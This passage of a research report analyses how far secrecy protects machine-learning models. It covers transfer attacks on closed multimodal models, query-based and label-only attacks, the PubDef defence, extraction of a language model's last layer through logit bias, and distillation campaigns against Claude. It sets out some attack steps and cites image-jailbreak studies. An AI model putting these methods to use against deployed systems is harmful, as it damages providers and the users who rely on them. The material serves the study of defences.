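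In the study's game, the defender decides whether to use a defended model, and the attacker decides which kind of surrogate to use. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, these are the target's error rates, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

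If the defender's choice of model is public, the attacker matches the attack to it. The undefended model then gets 58.16% of pictures wrong and the defended model 36.41%, so the defender picks the defended model.

If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of using an undefended model. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

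58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This simplifies to 23.32q = 6.40(1 − q), so q = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%. Substituting q into either side of the original equation gives an error rate of 36.07%. The attacker must also randomise, using an undefended surrogate about 5.3% of the time, so that the defender can't gain by favouring one option. This is a mixed equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing its odds.

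Hiding whether a model is defended reduces its error rate under attack from 36.41% to 36.07%. This gain of 0.34 points is small because attacks made with a defended surrogate work about equally well on defended and undefended models. An attacker who always uses a defended surrogate can guarantee an error rate of at least 34.84%, so secrecy could reduce the rate by at most 1.57 points here. The defence itself helps far more, as an openly defended model's error rate under attack is 21.75 points lower than an openly undefended one's.

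The largest gain from secrecy in the study was 1.04 points, for an attack called AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The gain was zero in seven of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. For example, with VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the defended model made fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker used, so the defender had no reason to choose at random. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

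A defender who follows the equilibrium and chooses at random also makes about 0.9 points fewer errors when nobody is attacking, because undefended models make fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures. The game leaves out this benefit. But if an attacker learns which kind of model is in use, they can match it every time, and the average error rate rises to 41.1%, compared with 36.41% for a defender who openly uses a defended model throughout. On these figures, choosing at random reduces errors under attack only if the chance of a leak is below about 7%.

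The comparison assumes that a defender who is open about the choice can't choose at random. But a defender could publish the odds and hide only the outcome. Both surrogates are equally good against those odds, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, and the error rate stays at 36.07%. This is close to what Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, because the only secret is a random choice that the defender can make again.

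The game also assumes a well-prepared attacker. An attacker who assumes the target has no defence will use an undefended surrogate, and a defended ImageNet model will then get 30.01% of pictures wrong instead of 36.41%. Against this attacker, hiding the defence lowers the error rate by 6.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 13.8 on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks had made the same assumption and so underestimated transfer attacks on defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised a defended model's error rate by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19.

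### Why the values differ so much

Secrecy saved 10 points in the RAND test and 0.34 points in the game, but the two figures measure the effect of hiding different information. Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker who knew everything with one who knew nothing. In the game, the attacker's surrogates have typically learned from the same training data as the target, and the only thing the attacker doesn't know is whether the target has a defence.

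The attackers also deal differently with not knowing the architecture. In the RAND test, the attacker guesses wrong and sticks to that guess, while in the game the attacker picks a surrogate that works reasonably well either way. Real attackers can hedge by using several surrogates together. In experiments by Jalwana and colleagues, two-class surrogates lowered the target's accuracy by 20.5 points when used singly and by 33.6 points in a group of three. An attacker who hedges this way loses less by not knowing the architecture, so a test with a single surrogate will tend to overstate how much protection hiding it gives.

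How much protection secret parameters give also depends on whether the model has a defence. The table below combines the strongest transfer attacks found by Fenaux and colleagues with the average accuracies that Bunzel collected for resistant models. The comparison is rough because the sets of models differ, although the budgets are the same. For undefended models, it assumes an attacker with the parameters can bring accuracy close to zero, as is usual at these budgets.

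| Model | Accuracy under attack, parameters known | Accuracy under attack, parameters secret |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | about 0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 53.4% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended | about 0% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet, defended | 46.7% | 63.5% |

Keeping the parameters secret adds almost nothing to an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on attacked pictures, but it adds about 29 percentage points for an undefended ImageNet model and about 17 for a defended model on either dataset. An attacker without similar training data would probably do less damage, which would raise the figures in the right-hand column. In the current figures, a defended model with published parameters gets more attacked pictures right than an undefended model with secret ones (53.4% versus 1.6% on CIFAR-10, and 46.7% versus 28.9% on ImageNet).

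## Can an attack built on another model fool a hidden one?

An attacker who has never seen a model's parameters can often fool it with adversarial examples made on other models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with altered pictures on five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Depending on the model, 56% to 81% of the pictures led it to describe a subject the attacker had chosen.

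### How a transfer attack works

The attacker doesn't need the target until the last step.

1. Download one or more public models that do a similar job to the target, to serve as surrogates.
2. Run projected gradient descent on the surrogates instead of the target, usually for between ten and a few hundred steps.
3. Send the finished picture to the target.

Many methods also resize, shift or recolour the picture before computing each gradient, so that the result depends less on details that matter only to the surrogate.

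A linear model with 1,000 inputs shows how much of the effect carries over. Suppose every weight has the same size, w, but some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs moves each input by ε in the right direction and shifts the score by 1,000wε. An attacker using a surrogate with 60% of the signs right moves 600 inputs the right way and 400 the wrong way. The wrong moves cancel 400 of the right ones, leaving a shift of 200wε, or 20% of the full effect.

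In general, an attack built on a surrogate with a share p of the signs right has 2p − 1 of the full effect, so at 50% it has none. Guessing each sign at random gives about the same result. The score typically moves by about 2.5% of the full effect, and is equally likely to move in either direction.

When a picture has many inputs, an attack that gets slightly more signs right than chance can move the score much further than random guessing. In the earlier example of a photograph with 150,528 numbers, a surrogate that got 60% of the signs right would move the score by 0.94, almost 80 times as far as random signs would.

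Real gradients agree much less than this. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients of different ImageNet networks and found an average cosine of about 0.006. For two lists of plus and minus signs, the cosine equals 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of signs that match, so about 50.3% of the signs matched.

Finished adversarial examples from different models seem to have more in common than the models' gradients do. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared the changes that attacks on different public CIFAR-10 models made to pictures. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.04 among ordinary models and 0.23 to 0.24 within two groups of adversarially trained ones. Finished examples are probably more alike because the shared part of the gradient adds up over many steps while the rest partly cancels, although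 the two studies also used different pictures and models.

An attack built on one model can fool another because developers train both for the same task on similar data, so the models learn similar features. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Pixel changes designed to fool some of these networks fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often.

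Researchers still disagree about which similarity between models matters most. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten main theories, including similar boundaries between answers, similar gradients and reliance on the same fragile correlations. They criticise most of the supporting experiments for using simple attacks, large budgets or models with weak defences.

### Using several surrogates

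An attacker can reduce the number of wrong signs by combining surrogates. If three surrogates each get 60% of the signs right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right on 64.8% of the inputs. This raises the surviving effect from 20% to 29.6%, and five surrogates raise it to 36.5%.

Real surrogates make some of the same mistakes as each other, especially if they have similar designs. In tests by Yang and colleagues on eight target models, attacks built on four networks from the same family succeeded 65.6% to 76.5% of the time, depending on the family. Attacks built on four networks from different families succeeded 78.5% of the time.

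Adding more surrogates raised the success rate further. A basic attack with a budget of 16/255 fooled the targets on 72.6% of 1,000 pictures when built on four surrogates, and on 93.2% when built on 20, all of them free to download. Using all 20 at every step takes five times as much computing as using four. But when the team drew a random four from the 20 at each step, the attack still succeeded on 88.4% of the pictures, with about as much computing as a fixed four. The gains slowed beyond 20 models.

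### Forcing a chosen answer

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the attacker's chosen answer must score above all others in both the surrogate and the target model. If an attack only damages the features behind the correct answer, the target model may give a different wrong answer from the one the attacker chose.

Yang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks using four surrogates. The pictures produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.1% of the time on the surrogates, but only 33.1% on four other models, all of which had defences.

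An attacker can't pick a label from a list when the model answers in sentences. A multimodal language model, or vision-language model, has an image encoder that turns a picture into lists of features. A connecting layer passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. The encoder inside a commercial product is usually secret, but several good encoders are public, including versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

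Jia and colleagues use two pictures, one to alter and one that shows the subject they want the target model to report. They alter the first picture until five public models give it features close to those of the second. Their attack moves a picture's features towards a chosen destination, whereas Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack moved them away from the original. It compares the pictures as wholes, matches ten groups of local features, and varies the brightness and colour at each step. In a smaller test on 100 pairs of pictures, leaving out the brightness and colour changes cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

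### Tests on commercial systems

Biggio and Roli recount that researchers first showed attacks transferring between different kinds of classifier, and later between deep networks. Commercial image services are a harder test because researchers don't know which model a service uses or how it alters a picture before the model receives it. In 2025, Yang and colleagues fooled Google's and Baidu's image-labelling services with some of their pictures.

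They also asked two commercial vision-language models, Qwen and ChatGLM, for a one-word label for each of 100 pictures. Their attack changed the label for 52 pictures on Qwen and 50 on ChatGLM, even though the surrogates were ordinary image classifiers. The test was lenient because it also counted a switch from one suitable word to another as a success.

The tests by Jia and colleagues are larger and ask for more. Each target described the altered picture and the picture with the chosen subject, in no more than 25 words each. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The August 2026 test used 1,000 pairs of pictures per model and a budget of 16/255:

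| Closed model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Success depends heavily on the attack method. The team ran seven earlier attacks on six slightly older closed models, using the same pictures, and their average success rates ranged from 0.1% to 58.9%. The new attack averaged 75.0%. If a company had tested its model only with the weakest of these attacks, it would have concluded that hiding the parameters was enough to protect it.

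Newer models are not consistently safer. The new attack succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and less often on all three GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate also fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but on Google's Flash models it rose from 77.6% for version 3.5 to 81.2% for version 3.7. Results from other studies are also mixed. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the success rate rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

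Filters that clean up a picture before the model receives it gave partial protection. On 100 pairs, saving the picture as a compressed JPEG cut the attack's average success only from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six filters cut it to 58.7%. The attack wasn't adapted to the filters, so an attacker who knew about them might do better. The small sample also overstated the attack's success, which averaged about ten points lower on the same six models with 1,000 pairs.

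The threshold for success matters even more. When Yuan and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.9, their own attack succeeded only 3.3% to 12.1% of the time on six closed models. Versions that reason before answering were no more resistant overall, with success rates of 3.3% to 15.0%. So these attacks often make a model report the wrong main subject, but seldom make it closely describe the picture the attacker chose. Changing the reported subject would be enough to get a banned product past an automated check, for example, but not to plant a precise false detail.

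### Why some studies found almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) searched for images that would make vision-language models ignore their safeguards. Across more than 40 open models, images built to attack one model had little or no effect on others, even when the surrogate and target shared an image encoder or a language model. Building images against eight varied models at once didn't help either. Images did transfer partially between near-copies, such as one model at two stages of its training, and transferred strongly when built against eight near-copies together. The researchers don't claim that transfer attacks on vision-language models are impossible.

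Gupta and colleagues, who report that a second team had independently found the same thing, explain it by where the attack acts. They imagine two networks that give identical answers to every input, although the second stores its internal features in a rotated form. A change to the input then does exactly the same harm to both. If an attacker instead changes the internal features of the first network, and makes the same change inside the second, the share of the harm that survives is

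R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction that matters most to the first network's output and the same direction after the rotation. For a random rotation of H features, R averages zero and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With 1,000 features, that is 2.5%, the same as for random signs in the earlier example.

The team thinks a picture acts on a vision-language model more like a change to internal features than like an input. The language model receives the picture only as features, in a form specific to that system's connecting layer. All such systems receive text as text, and the team found that text attacks carried over between them. Picture attacks carried over only when the models' features were already closely aligned.

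This can't be a general rule about pictures, given the 2026 results on closed models. The results probably differ because the attacks had different goals. Jia and colleagues only had to change what a picture appears to show. If the target's encoder reacts as the public encoders did, the language model will describe the wrong subject even though it is working normally. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a single picture that would change how the language model behaved across many requests, which depends much more on the internals of one system. Neither team tried both goals on the same models, so this explanation is an inference.

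Differences between encoders matter for ordinary descriptions too. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that targeted attacks transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, and that results varied drastically when the encoders differed. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues divided pictures into patches and compared the 20% that mattered most to each model. The overlap between a CLIP encoder and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as would be expected from two random selections of patches.

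An attack that concentrates on the patches most important to the surrogate may therefore make many of its changes in parts of the picture that the target hardly uses. Patches that relate to a caption of the picture overlapped better with those important to LLaVA, at 0.22. The team's attack concentrates on these caption-related patches, and it transferred better than earlier attacks of its type to both open and commercial models. A secret encoder gives some protection, but an attacker can overcome part of it by targeting the parts of the picture that any competent model would have to use.

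### A defence that depends on secrecy

Adversarial training stops many transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested LGV, a strong transfer attack, on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the commercial tests. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on a model with a defence from 2020. Attackers can recover some of the lost success by using defended surrogates, as the previous section described. For the developer, the main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

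PubDef, the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues propose, avoids most of that loss by protecting against a weaker attacker. This attacker can download every public model for the task and run known attacks on it. But the attacker doesn't have the target's parameters or training data, can't train or adjust a model, and can't send the target long series of queries. The team assumes this weaker attacker because they expect other measures, such as keeping parameters secret and limiting queries, to deal with the remaining attacks.

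An attacker who builds attacks on public models has a limited number of options, one for each pairing of a model with an attack method. The team treats the contest between attacker and defender as a game. In an example with four public models, the defender trains four models, each to resist attacks from one of them, and chooses among the four at random. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender classifies 73.0% of adversarial pictures correctly. A single model trained on all four attacks does better, getting at least 90.4% right against each attack.

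In the full method, the developer groups the public models by whether they were trained normally, adversarially, or to cope with damage such as noise and blur. One model from each group is enough, which meant three for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10, where there were two adversarial groups. The developer runs projected gradient descent on these models to make adversarial examples, then trains the new model on ordinary pictures and on those examples, labelled with their correct answers. Because the public models stay fixed, the developer can make the examples once, in advance. The team estimates that this takes about half as long as standard adversarial training.

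PubDef was tested against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. Each accuracy under attack given below is for the combination that lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
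| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lowers clean accuracy by only 1.8 points on ImageNet and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. It also works well against attacks that weren't used in training. Its accuracy against the worst of all 264 combinations was 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet than against the few used in training.

The 27-point lead over adversarial training on ImageNet probably overstates PubDef's advantage, however. The "best" model in that comparison is a ResNet-50 from 2020, the best published model with the same architecture as PubDef. A ResNet-50 from the same work is also among the 24 public models available to the attacker. If the two are the same model, as seems likely, the attacker had its exact parameters but not PubDef's. An attacker would not have the parameters of a resistant model that a company trained itself and kept secret. The CIFAR-10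 comparison doesn't have this problem, and PubDef still leads there by about 20 points.

Resistant models have also improved. The most resistant ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison comes within a percentage point of PubDef's accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial pictures, even when the attacker knows its parameters. However, it has a different architecture and may need far more compute to run.

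If PubDef's parameters leak, an attacker can use projected gradient descent to reduce its accuracy to 0%, whereas adversarially trained models keep some of theirs. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore warn against using PubDef in products that users can take apart. PubDef also does badly against attacks that use repeated queries, unless the developer adds a separate defence such as random noise.

The assumption that attackers can't train a model is even weaker. The team concedes that a determined attacker with enough money could collect data, train a private surrogate and perhaps get past the defence. They didn't test this, but Jalwana and colleagues showed that surrogates trained on an attacker's own pictures can be used to fool undefended models.

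New public models could also weaken PubDef. When the team trained it on CIFAR-10 without the models trained to withstand noise and blur, its accuracy under attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9%. A developer might therefore have to retrain PubDef whenever someone publishes a model trained in a new way.

No other team appears to have published a test of PubDef. Its developers tried attacks that combined four public models and found them no better than the best attack built on a single model. Yang and colleagues cite PubDef but tested their attack, which draws on 20 models, on other defences.

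## How much do a model's answers give away?

A transfer attack doesn't need any answers from the target. Query attacks use the target's answers to improve an adversarial example, and model extraction uses them to copy the model. Both become harder as the answers contain less information.

| What the attacker gets back | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| A score for every possible answer | How much each small change to the input raises or lowers each score |
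| Scores for the top few answers | The same, but only for answers near the top |
| A label only | Which side of a boundary between answers the input is on |
| A delayed or hidden reaction | At best the same as a label, but more slowly and less reliably |
| Nothing | Nothing, so only attacks that need no queries are left |

Hiding all but the top few scores makes targeted attacks harder. An attacker who wants the model to answer "triceratops" can't tell whether a change to the image has helped while that label is outside the top five. They can instead start with a picture of a triceratops and gradually make it look like the image they want misclassified, while keeping "triceratops" in the top five.

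### Estimating a gradient from scores

In the earlier three-input example, the score 2a − b + 3c − 0.9 came to 0.2. Suppose an attacker can see the score but not the weights. Raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, to 0.22. Dividing 0.02 by 0.01 gives 2, which is a's weight. The same test on b and c gives their weights, −1 and 3.

This method is called finite differences. In a neural network the slope changes as the input moves, so it is more accurate to measure on both sides of the original value:

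slope for input i ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the score, h is a small step, and eᵢ means that only the i-th number changes. Each number takes two queries. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, or about 301 days at 1,000 queries a day. Measuring on one side only would nearly halve that. But projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step, and ten steps with the two-sided method would take more than eight years.

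An attacker can save queries by changing all the numbers in an image at once, in a random direction, and seeing how the score changes. One such test reveals little, but many together give a rough estimate of the gradient. If the attacker tests q random directions at right angles to one another in an image with d numbers, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages q/d.

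With 200 directions and 150,528 numbers, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically only about 0.036. Yang and colleagues found an even lower average, about 0.006, between the gradients of different ImageNet networks, so a few hundred queries can give a better gradient than a typical single surrogate. The attacker takes a small step along the estimate, makes a new estimate and repeats.

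### When the model returns only a label

If the three-input model returns only "yes" or "no", a tiny change usually doesn't change the answer, so the attacker has to make larger changes until it flips. Lowering a flips the answer after 0.1, raising b flips it after 0.2, and lowering c flips it after about 0.067. Inputs with larger weights flip the answer sooner. Dividing 1 by each distance gives 10, 5 and 15, which are in the same proportion as the sizes of the weights (2, 1 and 3). The direction of each change gives the weight's sign, so the attacker can get everything the one-step attack uses from yes-or-no answers.

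The attacker finds each distance by repeated halving. If the answer is "yes" with no change and "no" after a change of 0.5, they try 0.25, then 0.125 or 0.375 depending on the answer. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Doing this for every number in a 224 by 224 image would take about 1.5 million queries, so attackers use random directions here too.

1. Find any altered picture that gets a wrong label, and use halving to find the boundary between it and the original.
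2. Turn the direction of the change slightly, and query the picture at the same distance from the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. If the label is correct, it reaches the boundary later.
4. Combine many of these results into a better direction, and repeat.

Each test in step 3 takes one query and reveals one sign. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that with q signs the squared cosine averages (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d. For 200 directions, this gives a typical cosine of 0.029, compared with 0.036 when the attacker can measure exact slopes. An attacker who has reached the boundary can therefore make up for the missing scores by testing about 57% more directions. The halving searches take additional queries, and so does finding a first picture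 with the wrong label.

Early label-only attacks used their queries inefficiently. The Boundary Attack of 2018 moved along the boundary almost at random and, as Xu and colleagues point out, made little use of earlier answers. Their tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures show how much the methods have improved. They counted an attack as successful if the total distance from the original was below about 16.4, equivalent to changing every value by about 8/255.

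Against one network, HopSkipJump, a widely used attack from 2020, reached an average distance of 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000. Xu and colleagues' attack did better when it chose its directions from a coarse grid of 9,408 numbers instead of all 268,203 in the picture, reaching 25.0 and 3.9 after the same numbers of queries. A version that also used gradients from two surrogates reached 9.9 after 2,000 queries. Hiding the scores is therefore less useful if the attacker also has good surrogates.

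### How few queries are enough?

Some attacks search for a good pattern of pluses and minuses instead of estimating the gradient. They flip the signs in large blocks of the picture, keep each flip that brings the boundary closer, then move on to smaller blocks. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved this method by choosing a better starting pattern. Their pattern is based on the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail and takes no queries to make. It reached a wrong label after an average change of 0.078 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.363 for random noise.

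They tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 0.05 per value (about 13/255). These are the success rates for different numbers of queries per picture:

| Label-only attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| New attack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% |

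The new attack's main advantage is at low query counts. The test used 200 pictures, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 4-point lead over ADBA at 200 queries could therefore be due to chance, but the 32.5-point lead at 50 queries could not.

Liu and colleagues also attacked image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. With the same limit on changes, their attack succeeded on 75% of pictures at Tencent, 90% at Baidu and 100% at Google and Imagga. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average, so a customer allowed 1,000 queries a day could fool a service with about 50 pictures a day.

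Targeted attacks still take many more queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker one picture that the target model already labels with the desired answer. On ImageNet, the direction towards such a picture led to the desired label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a picture of something else. The attack tests many variations on that direction, with one query each, and refines the first that works.

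| Target and limit per value | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

The ImageNet limit of 51/255 allows changes that a person would easily notice, so that row is weak evidence about subtle attacks. Giving the attacker 30 pictures of the desired class instead of one raised success on ImageNet at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

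Adversarial training protected the CIFAR-10 model much better than hiding its scores did, cutting the attack's success rate at 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 5.7%. It gives less protection against untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues' attack, for example, fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model about half the time within 1,000 queries.

### Delayed and hidden reactions

Some systems don't return an answer to the person who supplies the input. The sender of an email may learn a spam filter's decision only from whether anyone replies, and someone who posts a banned picture may have to wait a day to see whether it disappears. Similarly, an observer can infer something about the output of a self-driving car's model from how the car reacts.

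The delay slows attackers because most query attacks use each answer to choose the next query. If every reaction takes a day, 20 successive queries take 20 days. An attacker can save time by sending many versions at once. A single batch of about 1,000 evenly spaced changes replaces ten rounds of halving, but the owner is more likely to notice it. A hidden reaction can also be ambiguous. People leave emails unanswered for many reasons, so the sender may have to repeat a test several times before concluding anything about the filter.

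### Copying a simple model exactly

A query attack has to start again with each new picture. Model extraction takes more queries at first but hardly any after that. Lohn describes extraction as a risk to the owner both because someone else has a copy of the model and because the copy makes other kinds of attack easier.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. Reversing that last step gives

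ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b a constant. A model with d inputs, or features, has d weights and one constant to find. Each exact score gives one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. With two features, the attacker needs three:

| Input | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
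| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | First weight = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | Second weight = −2 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can predict its other answers. For instance, at (1, 1) the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the score should be 0.269. A logistic model with a 224 by 224 colour image as its input would take 150,529 queries to copy, or about 151 days at 1,000 queries a day.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their scores don't follow a single linear equation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recounts how earlier researchers made nearly exact copies of some small networks from their answers. Those methods don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger and more complicated. These models also take text as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a small numerical amount, such as 0.01.

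### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues went after a smaller prize: the last layer. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it first reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer then turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W·g

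Here g is the list of h numbers, and W is a table of parameters with one row for each token and h columns. An attacker can work out the width because the vocabulary is much larger than it. For example, a model with five tokens and a width of two gives five scores in each answer, but computes all five from the same two numbers. Once an attacker has two different answers, every later answer is a mixture of them.

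The same holds at full size. To find the model's width, the attacker collects scores for many random prompts and counts how many of the answers are independent, meaning that they aren't mixtures of the others. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 answers were enough. Rounding errors keep the mixtures from being exact, so in practice the attacker looks for the point where the remaining differences suddenly become tiny.

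Commercial services didn't return all the scores, but some returned enough to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. The attacker could add a large bias to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five beside a fixed reference token, then work out their scores relative to it. To find the width, the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more tokens than the width itself.

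With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on its models.

| OpenAI model | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

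OpenAI confirmed the widths, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. At its request, the team didn't publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models or extract their last layers.

The last layer is a small part of a model, and the team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. An attacker can't compute the gradient with respect to the input without those layers. The width is a clue to the model's size, which might help in choosing a surrogate. The result matters mainly because combining two convenient features, which had seemed harmless, revealed parameters that the company was keeping secret.

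After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when the attacker has both the bias and the probabilities, so a provider can raise the cost by not allowing both in the same query. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped users from combining two options that together gave probabilities for every token in a prompt.

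### Copying at scale

A company can build a rival to an existing model without its parameters by using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

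Later figures are larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, puts a single campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges. The campaign aimed to capture Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

The US government made similar accusations in September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

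That claim is much stronger than the published numbers support. They count exchanges but don't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The evidence that large-scale copying took place is stronger than the evidence of how much it achieved. Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

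### What is a copy good enough for?

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model extraction. A copy with high accuracy does as well as the original on some set of tasks, while a copy with high fidelity gives the same answer as the original on every input, even when the original is wrong. A competitor mainly wants accuracy, because customers don't care whether a cheaper model makes the same mistakes as Claude, as long as it writes code equally well.

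An attacker who wants to make adversarial examples needs much less. If the logistic model above rounded its scores to one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, and would calculate weights of about 0.85 and −2.2 instead of 1 and −2. The copied weights would be noticeably wrong, but their signs would be right, and the one-step attack uses only the signs. Jia and colleagues fooled commercial models using public image encoders that can't write a description of a picture and so would be useless as competitors to those models.

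The target's answers can also improve a surrogate. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who collect their own data, have the target label it, train a surrogate on it and refine the surrogate with further queries. The surrogates that Jalwana and colleagues trained on 24 classes needed about 24,000 labelled pictures. At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker could get that many labels from a target in 24 days. This would take far fewer exchanges than the millions in the distillation campaigns.

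A model trained on Claude's written answers might compete well with Claude and still be a poor surrogate for attacking it. It may write like Claude but process pictures with a completely different encoder, so pictures altered to fool it might not fool Claude. Text attacks might transfer better, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' tests. No one appears to have published a test of this on the distilled models named in the accusations.

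### Limiting what each answer reveals

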